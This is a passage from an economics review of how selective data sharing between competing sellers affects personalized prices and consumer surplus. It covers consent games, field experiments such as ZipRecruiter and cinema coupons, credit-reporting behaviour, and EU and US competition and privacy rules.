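A broker can also weaken B's position when B already knows every customer. Choe and colleagues suppose that A can buy the full data from a broker instead of accepting the selection B shares for free. A earns 0.25 with the full data, before paying for it, and 0.21 with B's selection, so the broker's offer matters only if it costs less than 0.04. If it does, B shares data on a wider range of customers to stop A from buying.

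As the broker's price approaches zero, B has to leave A with a profit of nearly 0.25, which it can do by sharing its data on almost all of the consumers in A's half. A's list price then approaches 1.00, and consumer surplus rises from 1.63 to only about 1.75, compared with 2.25 if A bought the broker's data instead.

### Sellers that buy data to protect themselves

The platform in *The Source of Data Value* sells no products of its own. It takes a percentage commission on sales and decides whether to offer the two sellers a data service for a fee, so as to maximize its income from both sources. The paper separates two reasons why a seller might pay:

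- The sales-revenue effect is the change in a seller's revenue when both sellers have data instead of neither.
- The competition-threat effect is the revenue a seller would lose if only its rival had data.

In the line model, ignoring any privacy costs, the first effect is −0.25 and the second is 0.375. The sellers again face a prisoner's dilemma, since both would be better off without the service but each would pay to avoid being the only one without data. If customers cannot withhold their data, the platform gains from offering the service as long as its commission is below one third. Above that rate, it would lose more commission from the fall in sales revenue than it collected in fees. At 15 percent, the platform gains about 0.14, while each seller's income after all payments falls from 0.425 to about 0.11. Consumers gain 0.50, minus any privacy costs.

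If customers can refuse to disclose their data and still buy, a platform can't pressure a seller to subscribe by threatening to serve only its rival. *The Source of Data Value* assumes that disclosure always has some privacy cost and that a seller can't commit to rewarding it, so customers reveal nothing to a seller that is the only subscriber. Its rival therefore has no reason to buy data in self-defense. The platform then offers the service only if sellers' revenue doesn't fall when both use it, and its fees take the sellers' entire gain.

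Consumers may still lose, depending on where the extra revenue comes from. Consumers as a group can gain too if it comes from customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. When everyone already buys, it can come instead from the rise in list prices that the paper's proposed cap would prevent. In that case, removing the threat can end the defensive purchases that lowered consumers' prices, while still allowing data services that raise prices.

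## Whether consumer consent prevents the harm

Without a consent requirement, sellers would not choose the harmless rule that shares [1/4, 3/8), because rules that raise A's list price earn them much more. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz find that requiring B to get each customer's permission before passing on her data can lead sellers to choose the harmless rule, but can also leave the most harmful one in place.

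### The opt-in game

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz add a consent stage at the start of the game. Customers, who each know their own location, decide simultaneously whether to let the sellers share their data. The sellers may then share data only on customers who consented. Within that limit, they choose the sharing rule that gives them the highest joint profit and divide that profit through a payment between them.

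A customer's consent allows B to share her data but doesn't require it to. If she refuses, B can still use its own data to set her price.

Suppose the customers in [0, 1/4) refuse and everyone else consents. Those who refuse are the customers who pay A's list price, and B can no longer give A a reason to raise it above 0.50. The sellers can then gain only by saving customers unnecessary travel, which they do most profitably by sharing data on the customers in [1/4, 3/8).

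No customer would want to change her decision. The customer at 0.1 refuses and pays A 0.50, but A would charge her 0.80 if she consented. The customer at 0.3 consents and pays A 0.40, and refusing would leave her 0.10 worse off. The customer at 0.8 can decide either way, because the sellers don't want to share her data. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists for any distribution of customers.

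The equilibrium used here is called a threat-free Nash equilibrium. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires only that no one can gain by changing their own decision, so it allows empty threats. For example, sellers could deter consumers from refusing consent by threatening a response that would lose the sellers money. The usual way to rule out such threats is to require that sellers respond profitably to every conceivable set of consenting customers. But some of these sets are so irregular that they have no measurable size, which leaves the sellers' profit from them undefined. A threat-free equilibrium requires a profitable response only to the actual set of consenting customers and to sets that differ from it by one person.

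Gradwohl and Tennenholtz also prove that this equilibrium is best for consumers among those that leave no customer worse off than without sharing. Sharing [1/4, 1/2) would raise consumer surplus to 2.063 instead of 2.016, but the sellers would not do it even with everyone's consent, because they lose money on customers to the right of 3/8.

The proof assumes that sellers can choose freely among the customers who consent. Customers might do better by bargaining as a group. If they offered data on [1/4, 7/16) as a single block, the sellers would still earn more by accepting than by sharing nothing, and consumers would gain more than twice as much as in the equilibrium.

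### When everyone near A consents

Now suppose that everyone in [0, 1/2] consents. The sellers share all this data, and A sets a list price of 2.50 that no one pays. If the customer at 0.1 refused, A would not recognize her and would offer her only the list price, so B could charge her 1.70. Her surplus would be 0.40, compared with 2.10 if she consents and pays A 0.80. Refusing alone would not change the list price, because she is too small a part of the market. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz acknowledge that this pattern of consent is also an equilibrium.

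Consent can fail to prevent the harm even when customers do pay A's list price. Suppose customers to the left of 0.1 refuse and the rest of A's half consents. The sellers then do best by sharing data on customers in [0.1, 0.3), and A's list price rises to 0.80. The customer at 0.05 pays 0.80 and would pay 0.90 if she consented. The customer at 0.2 pays 0.60 but would face the 0.80 list price if she refused. Neither wants to change her decision, although consumer surplus is only 1.74. Many other dividing points between 0 and 1/4 produce similar equilibria, because the more people consent, the higher the list price for anyone who refuses.

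The customers who lose the most cannot affect the outcome. The customer at 0.8 pays B 1.10 in the harmless equilibrium and 2.80 when everyone in A's half consents. B keeps her data to itself in both cases, so it makes no difference whether she consents. Her price depends on the decisions of customers at the other end of the line, who have no reason to consider their effect on her, which economists call an externality. A consent notice could accurately describe what B does with her data without indicating that her price would rise.

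### Would customers settle on the harmless equilibrium?

Gradwohl and Tennenholtz argue that the harmless equilibrium is focal, meaning customers would naturally settle on it because it is the best they can do without anyone losing.

The quarter of customers closest to A determine the outcome, and they could prevent the harm by refusing consent together. They all prefer the harmless equilibrium, in which they pay 0.25 less on average than when everyone in A's half consents, and once they had all refused, none would want to consent. Even if only the 1 percent of customers closest to A refused, A's list price would fall from 2.50 to just under 1.00, and customers in B's half would pay nearly 1.30 less on average. But those who refused would save at most two cents each, so they would have little reason to organize.

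Customers between 3/8 and 1/2, by contrast, are better off in the harmful outcome, where everyone in A's half consents. The customer at 0.45, for example, has a surplus of 2.45 in that outcome and 2.05 in the harmless equilibrium, where the sellers decline to share her data. These customers can't bring about the harmful outcome by themselves, but they would not support a campaign against it.

The harmless equilibrium also requires a lot of knowledge from customers near A, who each have to predict whether A would charge them more than its list price if it recognized them. If just the customers located between 0.24 and 0.25 got this wrong and consented, A would raise its list price and most customers would be worse off.

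The harmless equilibrium also gives consumers only 0.016 more than a ban on sharing would, while the equilibrium with a list price of 0.80 gives them 0.26 less. If these were the only two possible outcomes, consumers as a group would have to be about 94 percent sure of the harmless one to prefer a consent requirement to a ban. A ban would also cost the sellers their joint gain of 0.031, but that is small compared with the 0.26 consumers could lose.

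### If sellers can pay for consent

The opt-in game does not let sellers reward customers for consenting. If it did, the sellers could easily break the harmless equilibrium and raise A's list price to 0.80 by getting consent from customers between 0.1 and 1/4. Compensating these customers for their higher prices would cost about 0.02 in total, while the sellers' joint profit would rise by 0.25. The compensation is small because most of the harm falls on people whose consent the sellers don't need.

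*Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) takes a more favorable view of paid consent. In its model, a single seller can sell its purchase records to a third party, such as an advertiser. If the law enforces promises not to sell data, the seller can offer a discount to customers who allow the sale and charge more for a private version of the product. The paper finds that such a market for data is never worse for everyone involved than a ban on data sales or no limits on them.

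When the customers who value the product most also dislike data use the most, those with lower valuations prefer the data market because it makes the product affordable to more of them, while those with higher valuations may prefer a ban. In that model, customers are harmed by the use of their own data, so a discount goes to the people who are harmed. On the line, however, the sellers would pay customers near A, while most of the harm would fall on customers in B's half.

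### When customers send the data themselves

Ali and colleagues are much more optimistic about consumer control. In their model, the sellers start with no data. Each customer can prove her location to A, B, both or neither, and the sellers then make their offers simultaneously.

In the equilibrium described earlier, the customer at 0.8 reveals her location only to A, which offers her its product for free. B can infer only that she is somewhere between 3/4 and 1. A price of p would keep only the customers for whom 2θ − 1 is at least p, so B's revenue from this group is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.50. (Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's summary has loyal customers revealing their location to the nearer seller, which is the wrong way round.)

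The average customer's total cost, including travel, is 0.625, half what it would be if nobody had data. If customers can also reveal a range instead of an exact location, those in [1/4, 3/8) pay 0.25, those in the next sixteenth of the line pay 0.125, and prices keep halving towards the middle. Consumer surplus then rises from 2.375 to about 2.42. With or without such ranges, every customer is better off than in a market without data if the distribution of customers is symmetric and log-concave.

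The table compares customers' surplus in the two models:

| Customer's location | No sharing | Opt-in, harmless equilibrium | Opt-in, everyone in A's half consents | Customers choose who learns their location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| 0.3 | 2.20 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.45 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 | 2.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0 | 2.30 |
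| Average of all customers | 2.00 | 2.016 | 1.125 | 2.375 |

Customers in Ali and colleagues' model benefit from being able to hide from B and to send their data to A, but sending the data matters far more. Suppose B already knew every location, and customers could send theirs to A without B's cooperation. Everyone to the right of 1/4 would gain by doing so, and A's list price would stay at 0.50. Consumer surplus would be about 2.31, close to the 2.375 customers get when they can also hide from B.

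The customer at 0.8 would then pay B 0.60 whatever anyone else did. Even if A's most loyal customers also revealed their locations, the result would be the same as full sharing, which gives consumers 2.25. In the opt-in game, this customer would willingly let A see her data, but the sellers decide whether to use her permission, and she can't make B share.

Consumer control works this well only when sellers compete. Ali and colleagues find that customers facing a monopolist never gain from a choice between revealing everything and revealing nothing. They may even lose, because the monopolist can treat silence as a sign that a customer would pay a high price. Customers can still gain if they can reveal a range that contains their valuation. When valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this option raises consumer surplus from 0.125 to about 0.167, provided disclosure costs customers nothing.

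Even when sellers compete, disclosure has several equilibria. In one, every customer reveals her location to both sellers, and the most loyal customers pay as much as 1.00. Ali and colleagues therefore see a role for platforms, intermediaries or regulators in coordinating what customers reveal. They also assume that customers can prove their locations and know their own preferences when they decide what to reveal.

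### Consent before customers know what they want

People often decide whether to allow tracking on a news site or in a game long before they shop for the product whose price that decision will affect. *Personalization and Privacy Choice* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2025) models this timing. In the model, customers decide whether to share their data before they learn which product they prefer, weighing the expected benefits against how much they value their privacy. If they share, every seller can use their data.

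Customers who share can still buy at the list price, so a personalized price works as a discount from it. Raising the list price loses some anonymous customers but lets a seller charge identified customers more. As more people share, sellers therefore raise their list prices. This harms everyone who pays the list price and makes sharing more attractive to those who have not yet shared. There may be several equilibria, and every customer prefers the one with the least sharing.

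In one example with two sellers, 91 percent of customers share their data, although consumers as a group would do best if only about 47 percent did. Their surplus would then be 9 percent higher. Adding sellers can reduce consumer surplus because identified customers get better discounts, which encourages more people to share. In another example, everyone shares once there are six sellers, and consumer surplus is lower than with five.

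Rhodes and Zhou still find that a free right to refuse data sharing benefits every consumer, compared with a market where sellers have everyone's data, as long as some consumers use it. In their model, sharing data harms other consumers through its effect on list prices, even if the data reveals nothing about them. They distinguish this from an externality other economists have studied, in which one person's data helps companies predict what similar people want.

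Their timing would rule out the harmless equilibrium on the line, which requires customers near A to refuse and those farther away to consent. Suppose instead that half the customers at every location consent. B could then share data on the consenting customers in [1/6, 1/3), and A's most profitable list price would rise to 0.67. Without any payment, A's profit would rise from 0.125 to 0.153 and B's from 0.563 to 0.681. Consumer surplus would fall from 2.00 to about 1.85, and every customer who refused would be 0.17 worse off.

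People may be more cautious when they know what will happen to their data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* finds that they are more reluctant to share it, and ask a higher price for it, when its resale is salient. More refusals would help customers on the line even if refusing were unrelated to location. B could get A's list price up to 0.91 if nine in ten customers at every point consented, but only to 0.53 if one in ten did.

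## Evidence from real markets and the law on sharing

The harm in the line model occurs only if B gives A a chosen part of its data, A raises its list price, and B then raises its own prices. The field studies below have measured parts of this sequence, but none has measured all of it.

### One seller's experiment with personalized prices

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) report two experiments they ran at ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. In the first, in September 2015, they randomly showed each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices between $19 and $399. Raising the price from the usual $99 to $199 reduced the share who subscribed by only a quarter.

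They then estimated how an employer's response to price varied with what it had entered when registering, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered. From this they calculated the best single price and a personalized price for every employer:

| Pricing | Price | Revenue per prospective customer | Surplus per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
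| Personalized | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personalized, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

An extra subscriber costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is close to profit. Personalized prices raised revenue by 19 percent and lowered customers' total surplus by 25 percent. Yet 63 percent of employers would have paid less than $327, and these employers tended to be smaller. The loss in surplus came from a minority who would have paid far more. Capping prices at $499 removed nearly all of that loss and left the company with an 8 percent gain.

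The second experiment tested the recommendations on about 5,300 new customers. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at the old price of $99, $37.79 at a single price of $249 and $41.59 with capped personalized prices. The difference between the last two figures narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The experiment measured revenue, but the figures for customers' surplus are estimates from the demand model.

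This evidence comes from one company whose customers were businesses and whose managers expected no response from rivals, so it doesn't show how a competitor's list price reacts. The company's data was also far less precise than an exact location on a line. In a holdout sample, the researchers' preferred model predicted 77 percent of decisions correctly, about the same as guessing that nobody would subscribe. The data was still good enough to set profitable prices for groups of similar customers.

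Dubé and Misra also simulated restrictions on the kinds of data the company could use. Some of these restrictions left customers worse off than unrestricted personalization did, so limiting data doesn't reliably protect customers even when there is only one seller.

### Two cinemas

Dubé, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons*, varied the prices of two rival cinemas at the same time. The cinemas were in shopping malls four kilometers apart in a large Asian city, and the subjects were 18,000 phone users near the malls. People received a text message from one cinema, both or neither. The messages offered random discounts of up to 60 percent off the normal price of 75 yuan.

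The most profitable prices turned out to be lower than any the researchers had tested. They therefore estimated demand from the responses and used it to calculate the prices at which neither cinema would want to change:

| What the cinemas can target | Cinema A's prices | Cinema B's prices | Profit gain if only that cinema targets (A, B) | Profit gain if both target (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
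| Nothing | 19.29 | 18.86 | – | – |
| Location | 19.58 near A, 10.49 near B | 10.56 near A, 20.06 near B | 1.2%, 3.8% | 0.1%, 2.4% |
| Past cinema visits | 22.95 recent visitors, 18.60 others | 23.79 recent visitors, 17.78 others | 0.5%, 0.9% | 1.0%, 1.2% |

With location data, each cinema cuts its price almost in half for customers near its rival and barely raises it for customers near itself. With data on past visits, both cinemas charge recent visitors more because both see them as willing to pay more. Theory predicts this contrast between data on which seller a customer prefers and data on how much she is willing to pay.

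The last two columns also suggest which data the cinemas would share if each held its own. A cinema that already targets by location earns less once its rival does too, so it would keep that data to itself. But a cinema that already targets by past visits earns slightly more when its rival does too, so it might give that data away.

The results are milder than in the line model. Neither cinema's expected profit fell below its level with single prices, although the estimates left nearly an even chance that cinema A's profit did. Dubé and colleagues say this is because many people would otherwise have gone to neither cinema, so lower prices brought in new customers, and because neither cinema could see an individual's tastes exactly. The cinemas exchanged no data in this experiment, since a mobile phone operator held it all and sent both sets of offers.

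### Lenders that stopped sharing

The American credit card market provides the closest evidence on what rivals choose to share. Lenders report their customers' accounts to credit bureaus, which sell the records to other lenders. Reporting is voluntary, and a lender can buy records without supplying any. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) examines a tenth of the files at TransUnion, a large bureau, from 2009 to 2022.

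In 2013 the credit bureaus launched a product that combined a customer's past balances with what she had paid each month. Until then, rival lenders could not tell a customer who cleared a large bill every month from one who carried the same amount as debt. A lender earns fees from shops on the first kind of customer and interest on the second. With the new product, rivals could identify the big spenders and send them offers.

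Card lenders responded by withholding the payment data. The share of card accounts with reported payments fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022, and none of the six largest card lenders now supplies this data. Reporting increased for car loans, mortgages and unsecured loans. The researchers found that payment data is a weak predictor of a customer's profitability for car loans and unsecured loans.

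The lenders that stopped sharing data had more to lose. Their customers spent 31 percent more on average, and interest and fees after subtracting bad debts were 36 percent higher. Customers whose past lenders had revealed more about them also opened more new cards once the product appeared, so lenders that shared data did risk losing business to rivals.

In the line model's terms, these lenders refused to share data about customers on their own side. That fits the prediction that full sharing is unprofitable for an informed seller. It does not show that lenders share other records to raise a rival's prices. Lenders mainly hold data on their own customers, and they have a separate reason to share it, to avoid lending to people who will not repay.

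They also choose what to share by type of information, whereas B chooses by customer. Equipment lenders do the same. *Learning about Competitors* (2021) reports that the platform where they exchange contract records leaves out interest rates by design, as consumer credit bureaus typically do.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, had earlier required lenders to report credit limits. Cardholders shown by the new data to be lower risk then took out more cards from other lenders. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad interpret this as a sign of stronger competition and favor a similar rule for payment data.

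### Open banking

Open banking lets customers tell their bank to share their transaction records with another lender. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, count 49 countries that have adopted open banking policies. They find that it has helped consumers in Britain get credit and financial advice. Eroglu, Cornelli and colleagues (2026), in *Opening doors to open finance*, report early signs from several countries that such schemes reduce gaps in lenders' information and attract investment.

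In these schemes, the customer decides whether to share data, so they are closer to the models in which people send their own data than to those in which B selects it. Nam studied 2.3 million loan applications to Germany's largest online consumer lender between 2018 and 2022. Applicants with the lowest credit scores were about 30 percent more likely to share their bank records, and those who shared were approved more often and paid lower interest rates. The results do not show what happened to the rates of people who refused, which is where an indirect effect on list prices would appear.

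*Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2020) shows that, in theory, sharing could make the whole lending industry better off and every borrower worse off, even when borrowers choose whether to take part, because lenders can draw conclusions about anyone who declines. The Philadelphia Fed's *Banking Trends Who Benefits When Banks Must Share Your Data* describes a case in which new lenders become so much more efficient than banks that the data lets them take over as monopolists, and even the best borrowers pay more. If many new lenders compete, good borrowers gain instead. Ma, who studies open banking across Europe, says evidence on its competitive effects is scarce.

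None of these studies tests the kind of selective sharing that Choe and colleagues model. A proper test would need a record of which customers' data one seller gave another, and the receiving seller's list price before and after the data was shared.

Sales figures alone would leave much uncertainty about how consumer surplus changes. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) derives the largest and smallest changes that are consistent with a seller's prices and quantities in two periods, but its result applies only to a monopolist.

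### What companies are known to share

Companies share data with each other. A survey for the European Commission in 2017 and 2018 covered 31 countries and industries from farming to telecoms. Choe and colleagues report that most sharing took place within a company's own sector, and that most participating companies shared only a small part of the data they generated. This pattern is as consistent with ordinary caution as with selective sharing. The survey also did not separate personal data from other kinds, such as machine readings, which cannot be used to personalize prices.

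Online marketplaces that also sell their own products come closer to the model:

- Amazon gives independent sellers some raw data on who their customers are and what they bought, along with aggregate figures on market trends. It also lets them aim coupons at groups such as students, members of its Prime program, or people who have viewed or bought particular products.
- Alibaba and JD.com offer sellers free analysis based on customers' age, location, purchases, searches and brand preferences. Alibaba also provides a promotional tool that sellers can use to charge different customers different prices.

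The evidence documents these practices but not the motive behind them. Choe and colleagues call it conceivable that the Chinese platforms choose what to share so that both sides gain, but acknowledge that few details are available. Nothing they cite shows a platform withholding data on a seller's most loyal customers, which is the key feature of their model. Amazon's coupon tool may even do the opposite by letting a seller recognize people who have bought its product before. The seller could then set separate prices for its loyal customers, which would lower its list price in the model where consumers are spread along a line.

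The tools also set prices for groups, not individuals, which slightly reduces consumers' loss in the model's main example.

Dubé and Misra describe the current extent of personalized pricing as unknown. Some well-known cases are also ambiguous. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) cites a September 2000 statement in which Amazon described its varying prices as random tests.

### Competition law

Between 2016 and 2025, legislators adopted most of the newer rules discussed below. They are still revising some of them, so details may have changed by late 2026. The rules on agreements between competitors are much older.

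Article 101(1) of the EU treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a one-way disclosure of sensitive information can be enough to break this rule. If B gave A its data on everyone in [0, 1/2] and A raised its list price from 0.50 to 2.50, an authority would have a strong case if it could prove that the disclosure led to the increase. It would probably need that proof, because sharing customer records is not the same as sharing plans for future prices, which authorities treat most severely.

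The authority would have little reason to object to sharing [1/4, 3/8), since no list price rises and no customer is worse off. It can therefore distinguish the harmful rule from the harmless one under Article 101, but only with evidence of their effects.

Choe and colleagues suggest that data sharing could qualify for an exemption under Article 101(3) when it raises total surplus. But the exemption also requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, which is hard to meet because consumers lose under B's preferred rule.

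Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts similarly tend to weigh the effects of information exchanges between competitors, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not automatically illegal.

Harm from sharing would be hard to prove in practice. A's list price might have risen because of higher costs, and harmful and harmless transfers can look almost identical. Sharing the records of customers in [0.22, 1/2) raises most customers' prices, while sharing those in [1/4, 1/2) raises none, yet the two sets of records differ by only 3 percent of the market. An authority would need the list of shared customers, not just a description of the deal.

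A US credit reporting rule requires lenders that report data to do so "with integrity", which means including information if leaving it out would probably mislead others about a customer's creditworthiness. The rule concerns the risk of default and does not stop card lenders from withholding payment data. But it shows that a law can regulate which records a company leaves out as well as which it shares.

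### Notices, consent and bans

A 2019 amendment to the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalized a price. New York passed a law in 2025 that requires a similar notice when an algorithm sets a price using personal data. The FTC began studying this "surveillance pricing" in 2024 and published initial findings in January 2025.

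B's customers would see the same notice with or without sharing, because B personalizes its prices either way. The notice might lead them to compare prices, but at A they would find the list price that sharing had raised.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for passing on personal data and to explain clearly how it will be used. Consent can lead to either the harmless outcome or the most harmful one, depending on what customers near A decide. California's privacy law lets companies sell most personal data unless the customer opts out. This default is risky in the line model because A's loyal customers, whose refusal protects everyone else, make their data available if they do nothing.

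The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 goes further for the largest platforms. They must give a business that sells through them free access to the data it and its customers generate there. Access to personal data requires the customer's consent, and the data must relate to that business's products.

Suppose a data-sharing duty gave A the locations of its existing customers, those in [0, 1/4). A would charge them individual prices and cut its list price to 0.25 to attract others. Consumer surplus would rise from 2.00 to 2.125, although A's loyal customers would pay more. Those customers would be better off refusing to let their data be shared, and if they all refused, nothing would change. A duty limited to a seller's own customers is therefore unlikely to produce the harmful result, but a platform could still choose to share other records.

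*Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* notes that laws restricting personalized pricing are reaching legislative agendas, though policy often lags behind practice. A complete ban would stop every harmful rule on the line, and the harmless one too, because neither seller could use the data to set prices. Both sellers would return to a list price of 1.00, and consumers would get 1.75. That is more than the 1.125 or 1.63 they get under the sellers' preferred rules, but less than the 2.00 they get if B personalizes its prices and shares nothing. Banning only the sharing would therefore be better for consumers, provided A is already in the market.

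### Compulsory sharing

A government can require a dominant seller to share its data when that data keeps rivals out. *Can data openness unlock competition when the incumbent has exclusive data access* (Esteves and Carballo-Cruz, 2021) models an incumbent, B, and a potential entrant, A. B first sells as a monopolist at a single price and learns the location of everyone who buys. A then decides whether to pay a fixed cost to enter the market. If A enters, B competes with personalized prices and A with a list price.

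With t = 1, A enters if the entry cost is at most 1/8. This limit rises to 1/4 if B has to share all its data, and to 1/2 if the law bans personalized pricing. The three limits are A's profits on the line when only B has data, when both firms do, and when neither does. Esteves and Carballo-Cruz therefore recommend compulsory sharing for entry costs up to 1/4, and a ban on personalized pricing for those between 1/4 and 1/2.

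They assume that B would never share voluntarily. Adding the free selective sharing of Choe and colleagues gives these values for consumer surplus after A's entry decision, with v = 3:

| A's cost of entry | B keeps its data | B shares selectively | B must share everything | No personalized prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
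| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The zeros occur in markets where B remains a monopolist and knows every location. In the last row, B is still a monopolist but has to charge everyone 2.00.

When entry costs are low, the effect of a ban on personalized pricing depends on what B would otherwise do with its data. The ban leaves consumers 0.25 worse off if B would have kept the data, but 0.12 better off if B would have shared it selectively. Compulsory sharing is better for consumers than either a ban or no intervention, as long as A can still afford to enter.

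The duty has to specify which data B must hand over. If it required only a certain amount, B could comply by sharing [0, 1/2], which is half of its records and the selection that can harm consumers most. The duty would have to cover B's loyal customers, whose data B least wants to share. The behavior of American card lenders suggests how strongly companies would resist this.

Germany has had a related rule since January 2021. A company can hold "relative market power" if another business depends on its data, and refusing to give that business access for an adequate fee may be an abuse. The rule can expose a refusal to share, but on its own it doesn't protect against an offer to share too selectively.

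The GDPR also lets customers transfer their own data. If every customer of B did so, the result would be the same as under compulsory sharing. Esteves and Carballo-Cruz doubt that enough customers would, because a transfer takes time, many people do not trust companies with their data, and few would foresee that a transfer could lower their prices, especially before the new seller has opened. They add that compulsory sharing may reduce privacy, and that authorities would struggle to check whether a seller was obeying a ban on personalized pricing.

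A seller may also collect less data if it expects competition. When the product is worth between 1.5 and 2 to customers and entry is cheap, B charges more in the first period so that it sells to fewer people and collects data on fewer of them. It does this to make itself a less aggressive competitor later.

### A ban on data sales, a market for data, or neither

Dworczak and colleagues compare their market for data with a ban on selling customers' records and with no regulation. In their market, customers choose between a private version of the product and a cheaper one that lets the seller sell their records. Without regulation, every buyer has to accept that the seller may sell her record.

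Without further assumptions, any of the three can be best for all consumers. Which one is best depends largely on whether the people who value the product most are also harmed most by the use of their data. Suppose data use harms the least keen buyer by 0.10, and the seller cuts its price by 0.10 to keep her. A keener buyer harmed by 0.15 is then 0.05 worse off, while one harmed by only 0.05 is 0.05 better off. Prices also determine who can afford the product, which can outweigh this effect.

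If buyers who value the product more are harmed slightly more than others, nobody is worse off with a data market than with no regulation, but consumers are usually divided between a data market and a ban. If those buyers are harmed less than others, nobody is worse off with a data market than with a ban, but consumers are usually divided between a data market and no regulation. Where consumers are divided, those who value the product least tend to prefer the data market.

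Dworczak and colleagues also give a test that a regulator could apply when keener buyers are harmed more. A data market leaves everyone at least as well off as a ban if and only if the private version costs no more than the product would under the ban. On the line, A's list price plays a similar role, since a customer pays that price if A does not have her data.

However, a data market would do little about selective sharing between competitors, because B never shares the records of customers in its half, so those customers would have nothing to sell.
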